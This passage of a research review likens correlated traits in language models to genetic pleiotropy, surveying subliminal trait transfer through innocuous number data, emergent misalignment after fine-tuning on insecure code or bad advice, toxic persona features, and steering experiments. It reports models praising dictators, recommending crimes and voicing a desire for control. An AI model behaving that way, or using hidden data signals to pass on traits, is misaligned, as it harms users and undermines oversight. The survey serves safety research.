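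K is also symmetric, because the order of the gradients doesn't affect their inner product. Sundararajan and Krichene (2022), in *Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, used this symmetry to study whether people who contribute data to a model benefit from it in proportion. They proved that contribution and benefit should balance on average under simple gradient descent, if the training data and later uses come from the same distribution. For traits, the symmetry implies that a push on X should change Y as much as an equal push on Y changes X. If warmth training increases flattery but flattery training doesn't change warmth, the cause may be the choice of training data, or something the first-order account leaves out.

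A non-zero product can also be misleading. Comfort data might contain compliments, in which case some of the data for X are really data for Y. Fine-tuning can also have general side effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that some measures, such as hallucination, rise with fine-tuning on either benign or malicious data. The researchers therefore subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code to isolate the effect of malicious data.

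### Where the approximation fails

The formula is most accurate for a single small step. Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between its predictions and the actual changes in loss at each step in a small network that recognised handwritten digits. But over a long training run, the weights move and the gradients change with them. Researchers usually save only some of the checkpoints, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that calculating gradients only at those points can make the estimates less accurate.

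Even a tiny overlap between gradients can have a large effect if it persists. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) gave two digit-recognising networks identical starting weights. They trained one, the teacher, on real digits. They then trained the other, the student, to match three of the teacher's outputs on images of random noise. These three outputs did not stand for any digit. The student still learned to recognise 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

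The gradients for the two tasks were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction), but their inner product was positive in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student learned its assigned task as well as before. The inner product therefore caused the transfer here, even though someone measuring a single step could easily have taken it for zero.

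Shared starting weights matter in this experiment. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows that, in an idealised single step, imitating the teacher's unrelated outputs can't push the student away from the teacher's task if both start from the same weights.

In language models, the training method also affects whether a trait passes from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model, for example, that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. Student models trained on these numbers came to prefer cats too. Plain gradient descent reduced the training loss about as well as Adam, a method that scales each weight's step separately, but only Adam transferred the preference. The gradients contained a weak push toward the preference, but under plain gradient descent a few weights with very large gradients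 outweighed it. Blank and colleagues mention that another team achieved transfer with carefully tuned plain gradient descent, but Blank's team could not reproduce that result.

The preference for cats and the choice of numbers are coupled in these models. Blank and colleagues found that one direction in the activations largely explains the transfer, because it affects both. The numbers contain no visible reference to cats, so anyone reading the data would have expected it to have no effect on the preference.

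A coupling may also appear only after training has begun. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Before the models trained on insecure code, the gradient of a random insecure example matched those of the harmful answers better than that of a random secure example 43.1% of the time in a Mistral model and 55.2% in a Qwen model, close to the 50% expected by chance. After that training, the figures were 86.5% and 60.4%. However, the method used compressed gradients from only the last four layers, so it may have missed an earlier connection. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that the first training step on insecure code already predicted the later shift toward misalignment.

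### Copying without recombination

Gilestro compares training a new model on a single parent's output to asexual reproduction. The comparison fits a copied checkpoint even better, because the copy inherits all of its parent's weights. In genetic terms, the recombination rate between any two traits is zero, so linkage disequilibrium never decays.

Traits persist in a similar way in public family trees of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about two million models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face and found that properties such as language, task and licence often stay the same from parent to child. When a property did change, it usually changed in one direction far more often than in reverse. Separate branches of a family can therefore acquire the same combination of properties even if nothing inside the models connects those properties.

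A persistent correlation is much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism in AI models than in Conner's radishes, where nine generations of recombination could have separated the traits. If warmth and flattery remain correlated through nine fine-tuned descendants of one chatbot, it may be because nothing in the nine training runs tended to separate them.

### Substitutes for recombination

The closest substitute for recombination is to retrain from the same checkpoint with part of the training data left out. Reddy and colleagues did this with Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, then trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of an automated attack on the models' safety rules fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model.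 Scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full collection. Much of the data's usefulness could therefore be separated from its harm to safety.

A model trained this way resembles a recombinant, except that researchers can create it in one generation instead of waiting for chance. But when Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the examples, the attack on the Llama model succeeded 39% of the time, about as often as with no removal. Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of two identical examples may change nothing even though the pair has a large influence. And if each reply is both warm and flattering, deleting replies removes both qualities together.

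In that case researchers could reshuffle the qualities instead. For example, they could rewrite the replies so that warm and cool ones were equally likely to contain compliments. This would remove the association from the data, as random mating eventually would. Cruder shuffling is harder to interpret because, unlike recombination, it can destroy the cause itself. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers in a teacher's responses, or paraphrasing the responses, destroyed the hidden signal.

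Merging two models' weights looks more like sexual reproduction, and Gilestro treats it as the counterpart of recombination. The usual method is to average the weights, which can combine separate skills but dilutes a skill that only one parent has. Gilestro merged three specialists built on a model with 7 billion weights. On easy tasks, the merged model scored 0.87 overall, compared with 0.81 for the best specialist. On hard tasks, both scored 0.41, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50.

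Averaging a trained model's weights with those of the original model is a poor test of whether traits can separate, because it shrinks all the changes from training together. Suppose training has added a change u for warmth and a change v for flattery to the starting weights θ₀. Averaging gives θ₀ + (u + v)/2, which halves both changes. Any other mixing ratio would also scale u and v by the same factor, so the traits would weaken together even if their causes were completely separate.

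Swapping sections of the weights would be closer to how chromosomes recombine. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that adjusts the boundaries at which it combines two models. If the weights for warmth and flattery lay on opposite sides of a boundary, the combined model could inherit one trait without the other. A model that clearly had only one of them would show that the traits are separable, but failing to find one would show little, since the traits might have separate causes that lie in the same layers.

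Merging can also fail because the parents are incompatible. Gilestro had three families of language models learn a new skill in each of six generations. In families that also merged with one another every generation, accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27, while families that never merged reached 0.80. A nine-generation test like Conner's might therefore destroy the traits before it separated them. Gilestro found that merges failed mainly when the parents had learned conflicting conventions, and that the distance between their weights predicted failure poorly.

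### Three grades of correlation

A correlation between traits in AI models can have three grades:

- **Shared mechanism:** some internal structure affects both traits, whether or not anyone ever described them together.
- **Learned coupling:** the model acquired a causal tie between the traits because its training text described them together, for instance in many stories about charming flatterers.
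- **Bundling by process:** the traits only co-occur, with no causal tie between them.

Learned coupling has no good counterpart in genetics, because it begins as co-occurrence and ends as a causal tie. It may even run through a single feature, so steering that feature would change both traits just as it would under any other shared mechanism. In principle, two training experiments could tell the grades apart:

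| Grade | Train the existing checkpoint on X alone | Pre-train a new model on text that never associates X with Y, then train it on X |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | Y changes | Y changes |
| Learned coupling | Y changes | Y stays the same |
| Bundling by process | Y stays the same | Y stays the same |

The experiment with a new model is far more expensive, so researchers will often know that two traits are coupled without knowing whether the training text coupled them.

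Traits can also be coupled through behaviour, as in mediated pleiotropy. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so a warm opening such as "What a great idea!" might make the model more likely to agree with a false claim two sentences later. Researchers could test this by giving the warm model a neutral opening and letting it continue. If its agreement fell to the level of the original model, the opening words were responsible. If agreement stayed high, something else connected the traits. This test is cleaner than adjusting for body mass index, because researchers can fix the opening words exactly. The inner product can't distinguish the two cases, since it may be non-zero in both.

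### What the analogy gets wrong

Unlike mutation, training is directed. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the loss, so it can strengthen or weaken a coupling. Models also pass on what they learn. In Gilestro's experiment, each child started with the weights its parent had acquired through training. Lamarck proposed this form of inheritance for animals, but biologists rejected it.

Mitchell and Cheney point out another difference. A new neural network starts with random weights and learns everything from data, while an organism inherits the results of evolution. Fine-tuned models are more like organisms in this respect, so the analogy fits a family of models that share a checkpoint better than models that different companies trained from scratch.

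Gilestro argues that almost all of population genetics transfers to AI, but one of the paper's predictions about recombination failed. The paper predicted that families that could refuse to merge would do so more often as their partners had fewer new skills to offer. Instead, refusals rose with each generation, regardless of what skills the partners had.

The analogy also lacks a recombination rate, so developers can't estimate how long it would take to separate two traits. Gilestro notes that nobody can yet measure how entangled two real skills are.

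## Do persona features tie distant behaviours together?

The best evidence for something like pleiotropy in language models comes from emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Several teams have linked it to persona features, directions or small subspaces in a model's activations that represent a kind of character. Steering one of these features can change many harmful behaviours at once, so a shared mechanism can tie distant traits together. It is less certain how much of emergent misalignment depends on such features, and there seem to be several of them.

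### Insecure code and the educational control

Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests in which the assistant's answers contained undisclosed security flaws, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack. After this training, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code.

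A second language model gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. According to Mohammed Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a wider set of 48 preregistered questions. Many later studies use only the eight selected questions, so their rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

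Some of the eight questions may also be too close to the training data. One asks how to make a quick buck, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a model trained on risky financial advice could plausibly answer it badly without having generalised to a new subject.

Betley's team also ran a control that has shaped most later explanations. They kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both datasets, so it can't have caused the misalignment by itself. The datasets differed in what the answers implied about their author. Giving flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is helpful, but slipping it to an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious.

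Co-occurrence in the fine-tuning data also can't explain the result, because those data contained only code. Either something in the model already connected insecure code to praise for dictators, or fine-tuning created the connection as a side effect.

### The toxic persona feature

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched for such a connection in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that insecure code was not special. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of several other subjects also made it broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. They then compared the models' activations before and after fine-tuning:

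1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, which produced a dictionary of 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had grown the most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment.
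4. They examined the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most powerful feature was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Misalignment fell when the researchers subtracted the feature from the misaligned models, whether those models had been trained on code or advice. The same feature therefore affected several behaviours in models with different training data.

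Wang and colleagues suggest why training on bad car advice would strengthen this feature. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in pre-training and still steer the finished model. Strengthening an unpleasant character makes bad car advice more likely, which lowers the training loss. It also makes the character's other habits more likely, even though the training examples don't include them.

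An experiment with reinforcement learning makes it harder to argue that the models simply copied a misaligned writer. The incorrect advice in the fine-tuning data came from a language model that the researchers had told to be wrong, so the text might have contained other traces of that instruction. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers still produced broad misalignment, and in its written reasoning the model sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

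### The same test in four open models

Wang's team worked with OpenAI's models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four models with public weights. For each model, they trained a misaligned version on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and an aligned version on good answers about the same subject. Comparing the two versions cancelled out changes in features that were due only to the subject.

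They then chose 25 to 39 features per model, mostly because the features' descriptions mentioned things like manipulation, sarcasm or attempts to bypass safety rules. They steered the aligned model with each feature.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% |
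| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% |

Steering Gemma 3 with a single feature had a larger effect than any of the fine-tuning runs on harmful answers, which had produced rates between 17% and 35%. The feature normally activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. When steered, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, although it sometimes added that they were hypothetical.

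The researchers also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from those that had changed most in fine-tuning. The average best misalignment rate was at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked features, so pushing the activations in an arbitrary direction is not enough to produce the higher rates. But four in five hand-picked features had no clear effect, and features that had changed more during fine-tuning were no better at causing misalignment. A suggestive label and a large increase after training are therefore weak evidence that a feature causes a behaviour.

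Steering could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniacal declarations lowered it to about 1% in all three subjects. Strengthening a Llama feature that fine-tuning had suppressed, which was connected with statements about being an assistant, cut the medical model's rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. However, the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reverse it, so fine-tuning may have worked through other features.

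### Predicting a model's character from its training data

If persona features carry traits from the training data into behaviour, measuring them should help developers predict side effects. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues used system prompts to elicit a trait, such as evil, and then its opposite from the same model. The persona vector for that trait is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases, so finding it doesn't require a misaligned model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe how Chen's team then screened training data by projection. The projection of an answer is v·a, where a is the answer's average activation and v is the persona vector scaled to length one. A dataset whose answers have unusually high projections is more likely to strengthen the trait.

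Wang's team found that the toxic persona feature could also give early warning of misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures with different proportions of correct and incorrect examples. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Visible misalignment required about 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. One would expect this if the feature were an intermediate step between the data and the behaviour, but the feature might also be a sensitive indicator of some other change.

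Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, varied the character more directly. They had a model answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars while playing an evil, a sycophantic or a fabricating character. Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on the answers showed the same character when asked about subjects outside their training data. Models trained on the evil character's answers became much more misaligned than models trained on incorrect advice. They also kept their scores on a test of general knowledge, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered those scores. Su's team concludes that models acquire a disposition rather than a collection of errors.

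The comparison was somewhat uneven, though. Answers from a model playing an evil character probably contain more open malice than answers that are merely wrong, so training on them is closer to training directly on the behaviour being tested. The incorrect advice came from Wang's study, where it made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but it had almost no such effect on the smaller models here.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, show that misalignment can be partly predicted without identifying a persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how models represented each test question along 150 random directions. These measurements accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in the models' alignment scores after fine-tuning. Zhang's team suspects that the persona framework is "more high level and correlational than mechanistic". Better prediction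 would not settle whether the framework is mechanistic, because a persona feature could predict misalignment well without causing it.

### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf extracted a subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saved it before any misalignment training, then tested causation by removing the subspace and adding it. Wang's and Vetter's teams had selected their features by looking at models that were already misaligned.

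To find the subspace, Nadaf had the model write answers about medicine, finance, extreme sports and code. Nadaf then ran each answer through the model twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The answer's wording was identical both times, so any difference in the activations had to come from the system prompt. For each domain, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of these differences. They form a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space.

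If one persona mechanism serves all four domains, their subspaces should overlap. The overlap between two of them is the average squared cosine of the angles between their matched directions:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄)/4

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Two random subspaces of this size have an expected overlap of 4/5120, or about 0.0008. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, which is 657 times as high as the expected overlap for random subspaces.

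The ratio is so large partly because random subspaces in such a big space hardly overlap. The overlap itself, 0.513, is easier to interpret and means that the domains share about half of their persona subspaces. Subspaces for writing style, found in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.801. Nadaf therefore checked whether the shared persona subspace was a style subspace. The two had an overlap of 0.182, so they are mostly distinct.

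Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. With the directions as the columns of a matrix U, each activation h becomes h′ = h − UUᵀh, the same ablation as for a single direction. Nadaf also added the subspace to the original model, and removed it from a model that had already become misaligned. Each test had a matched control that applied the same intervention to a random component of equal size.

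| Intervention | Result | Matched random control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | Misalignment falls from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Add the subspace to the untouched model | Misalignment rises from 0.0% to as much as 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Remove the subspace from the misaligned model as it generates answers | 36% of the misalignment disappears | No reduction |

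The effect of adding the subspace grew with the dose, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. At the highest dose, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions.

Removing the subspace after training was much less effective. The estimate of 36% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 52%. Removal may have less effect at that stage because a misaligned model also expresses its misalignment through other routes, or because it is a weaker intervention. Nadaf's attempts to edit the subspace out of a finished model's weights also failed.

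### What the removal test can show

The fall from 27.7% to 0.0% is the most striking of these results, but removing the subspace also eliminated the bad advice that the model was supposed to learn. Its score on this narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Nadaf had required in advance that it fall by no more than 0.05. If the model never learned to give bad advice, there was nothing to spread to other subjects. The result therefore doesn't show whether the narrow and broad behaviours share a mechanism, just as deleting a whole chromosome removes two traits together whether one gene caused them or two.

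The loss of the narrow task might look worse than it was, because Nadaf measured that task on the same alignment scale as the broad misalignment. Any intervention that made all answers more aligned would therefore appear to destroy it. But Nadaf did not test whether the model could still portray a bad character when asked, so the intervention may have removed its ability to represent such characters altogether.

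The random control is also limited, because the random subspace had the same number of dimensions but probably carried less of the model's normal activity, so removing it would do less damage. Nadaf did rule out one form of damage, which is damage to a direction that represents being an assistant. The persona subspace overlaps considerably with that direction, but removing only the part outside it still reduced misalignment to 0.0%.

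Adding the subspace involves no training, so it avoids the problem of the lost task. For this model, the evidence that the subspace can produce broad misalignment is therefore stronger than the evidence that misalignment can't form without it.

These results all come from one model with 14 billion weights. Drake and Eberstadt ran similar tests on the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 and found weaker results. They took a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. They also ablated the misalignment direction of a model that had learned bad medical advice. Its misalignment fell from 21% to 10%, while ablating a random direction left it at about 22%.

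They then built a persona vector by Chen's method, without any data on emergent misalignment. Adding it to the original 32-billion-weight model raised misalignment to 11.5%, which supports Nadaf's finding that a structure found before fine-tuning can be enough. But ablating it from the medical model did not reduce misalignment at all. So a persona vector can produce broad misalignment in a model whose own misalignment depends on something else.

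Training can also work around an intervention. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from the persona direction while it learned bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller version from about 24% to 50%. Nadaf argues that the two studies' results differ because training can compensate for subtracting a fixed amount, whereas a projection removes the direction entirely.

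### Inference or accumulation?

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why narrow training changes a model's behaviour on other subjects. In one, the inference account, the model treats its training data as evidence about who wrote it. People who are reckless about one thing are often reckless about others, so it is useful for a model to have one representation of the author that it uses on every subject. Training on a few thousand flawed programs changes that representation, which changes the model's behaviour on every subject.

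In the accumulation account, broad misalignment is the sum of the side effects that training on the narrow task has through shared weights, with no character involved.

The educational control favours inference, since the same code had different effects depending on what it implied about the author. Nadaf looked for this difference in the first training step. The insecure dataset pushed the model toward misaligned answers more than the educational one did in 69% of 75 prompt groups. But the difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared, and a step on harmless chat pointed more closely toward misaligned answers than a step on insecure code did. Most of the initial push was therefore unrelated to bad intent, as the accumulation account would predict.

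After training, the difference between the two datasets disappeared from the model's answers. Versions trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and versions trained on educational code gave 4.5% to 8.0%, which if anything reverses the expected order. Betley's control still supports the inference account for GPT-4o, but Nadaf's evidence that intent matters in the Qwen model comes from gradients, not behaviour.

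The accounts also make different predictions about variety. If the model is drawing conclusions about an author, a fixed amount of bad data should affect it more when spread across four domains than when confined to one. If side effects merely accumulate, there is no reason to expect this. Nadaf found that training on bad data from four domains together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than merging four models trained on one domain each, and by 13.0 nats more than training on equally varied harmless data.

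These gains were only about a tenth of the total change. When Nadaf also accounted for changes in the probability of aligned answers, the comparison with the merged models reversed, and the advantage over harmless data shrank to 6.3 nats. The judged answers also could not confirm the effect of variety. Overall, the result slightly favours inference.

Zhang's team found another sign that bad intent can't be the whole explanation. When they fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but the upvoted answers caused some too.

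The training method also affects how much misalignment appears, which neither account predicts by itself. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, produced 0.3%. They suggest that a small addition has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses the existing persona as a shortcut. Training on bad medical advice produced more than 20% misaligned answers with both methods. A model may therefore contain a shared mechanism that only some training runs use.

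### One persona or several?

Some evidence suggests that different kinds of bad data act on the same structure. Nadaf compared three models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction. The similarity was 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random changes.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for components shared by three versions of a smaller model, each trained on one of the same three subjects. They ranked the attention heads, which move information between tokens, by their contribution to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Restoring the original output of each version's top five heads cut misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports.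 Restoring random heads from the same layers had less effect.

But these three datasets also share a format, in which people ask for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this explains much of the similarity. In a model called Olmo, the misalignment direction from medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the one from financial advice, but −0.04 with the one from insecure code. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Rewriting the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, reduced the resulting misalignment by 52.5% on average.

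Drake and Eberstadt likewise found only partial sharing. They corrected for activations varying much more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated directions look similar. After the correction, the directions for insecure code and medical advice had a similarity of 0.27, and other pairs of subjects had 0.03 to 0.12. Directions from repeated training on the same insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so random differences between training runs can't explain the low figures. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studied a related effect and reports nearly perpendicular directions for different datasets, which it describes as strong evidence against a single "evilness" vector.

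Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. In Wang's study, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and thirteen datasets and found that models with the same misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions could misbehave in different ways.

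The features are therefore more like pleiotropic genes with overlapping effects than a single gene for evil. Each can affect several behaviours, but suppressing one won't necessarily suppress the others.

Li's team rejects the idea that emergent misalignment is a change of persona. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the training data, using the original model's activations. After training, the models were more misaligned on prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. When the researchers instead told models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

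This is good evidence that misalignment doesn't spread evenly, but weaker evidence against a shared feature. A persona feature could produce the same pattern if it became more active on prompts that resemble the training data. The correlations also compare averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. The average for the evil instruction also obscures large differences between models. The correlation was −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as after training on insecure code, but +0.69 in Gemma. The failure of directions to transfer between code and advice is more direct evidence against a shared feature, because it comes from an intervention.

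### A damaged repertoire of characters

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose a rival explanation. A model might lose some of its ability to keep characters apart, rather than switch to a worse character. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. They compared original models with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code.

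After training on insecure code, the models chose extreme answers more often. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. The models also answered less consistently when asked the same question again while playing the same person. A measure of this consistency fell by 75% on average across four model families. The models' general knowledge did not measurably decline, so they had not simply become less capable.

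Much of this damage also occurred after training on harmless code, so only the rest can help explain misalignment. The secure version of GPT-4o gave extreme answers 48% of the time, and consistency fell by 60% on average in the secure versions.

Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of one Qwen model as it prepared to play 1,000 different people. In the final layer of the insecure version, the activations for these characters varied along fewer directions than before. The measure of this variation fell by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than in the secure version. Moving every character the same distance toward evil would not have changed this measure, so a simple shift of persona can't be the whole explanation. Over all layers, however, the difference between the two versions averaged only half a percentage point.

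The questionnaire results are another reason to doubt that training on insecure code simply switches a model to an evil character. The original models placed less value on care and fairness when they played toxic characters, but most models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when they answered as themselves.

The steering experiments are harder to explain by collapse. Nadaf added one chosen subspace to a model that had undergone no harmful training, and the model became coherently misaligned. Adding a random vector of the same size did not have this effect. A general loss of distinctions between characters wouldn't explain why that particular subspace mattered. Adding the subspace may also blur the characters, but Nadaf did not measure this.

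Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both shift toward a worse persona and lose distinctions between personas. To separate the two effects, they suggest training a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve its original answers in role-play. If the model still became misaligned while its other characters stayed distinct, the shift in persona alone would be enough to cause misalignment.

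## Can co-occurrence in training text become a shared mechanism?

Persona features exist before anyone fine-tunes a model on bad examples, so pre-training must have created them. They probably come from the way people write about characters. If so, traits that merely appeared together in the text could come to share a mechanism.

Researchers can test this by training a model on documents about an invented character. The results so far show that co-occurrence can create a causal link between two traits, at least when the documents firmly connect them.

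### Characters as bundles of traits

Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated propensities. The research group argues that a model holds personas as bundles of traits that appear together in its pre-training data. Training the model on some of a persona's traits should therefore tend to bring out the others.

Persona directions form at different points in pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* followed OLMo-3 7B through 17 checkpoints. The first directions that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The direction for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pre-training. The researchers attribute the order to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text.

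The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they steered the finished chatbot. The model therefore forms internal structure from text early, and later training refines it. But the study tracked each trait separately, so it doesn't show that traits that occur together in the text also become connected in the model.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), states the idea most fully. It argues that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting text involves predicting the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies chatbot users read.

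Like the inference account of emergent misalignment, their theory treats training examples as evidence about a character. Characters who would probably have given the answer in an example gain weight:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose a model initially gives a careless programmer 99 times as much weight as a malicious one, and the malicious programmer is twice as likely as the careless one to produce the kind of flaw in the training data. Each example then doubles the odds that the programmer is malicious. After seven examples the odds are 128 to 99, and after ten they are 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. The malicious programmer's other habits become more likely too. Real training only roughly resembles this calculation. Marks and colleagues think the evidence rules out the strict view that fine-tuning only changes these weights.

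The same reasoning applies to side effects that don't involve malice. The forum version of *the persona selection model* describes two examples from Jan Betley and colleagues' work on what they call weird generalisation. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but behaved like the evil Terminator when a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film. In both cases, the fine-tuning data supplied one part of an association and pre-training had already supplied the rest.

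Plain statements can have a similar effect. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that post-training builds the Assistant by reusing representations from pre-training, including those used for characters in books. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pre-trained model usually work well on the chatbot made from it, and in one study fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the chatbot. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active on text in which people show those traits, and adding them to the activations produces the same traits in the Assistant. Marks and colleagues caution that features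 from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate reuse.

### Evidence that fits less well

Some chatbot behaviour is unlike that of any character people write about. Models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Researchers can also search for strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why any character would find such strings persuasive.

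Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, much as a poor author might give a clever character a foolish line. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because odd behaviour can hardly ever count against the theory if any behaviour that doesn't suit the character can count as a bad portrayal.

Another experiment suggests that the Assistant's traits can affect what a model writes even when it isn't speaking as the Assistant. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a dice problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads", the outcome that suited the Assistant's preferences, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the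 test, the pre-trained model it was built from usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

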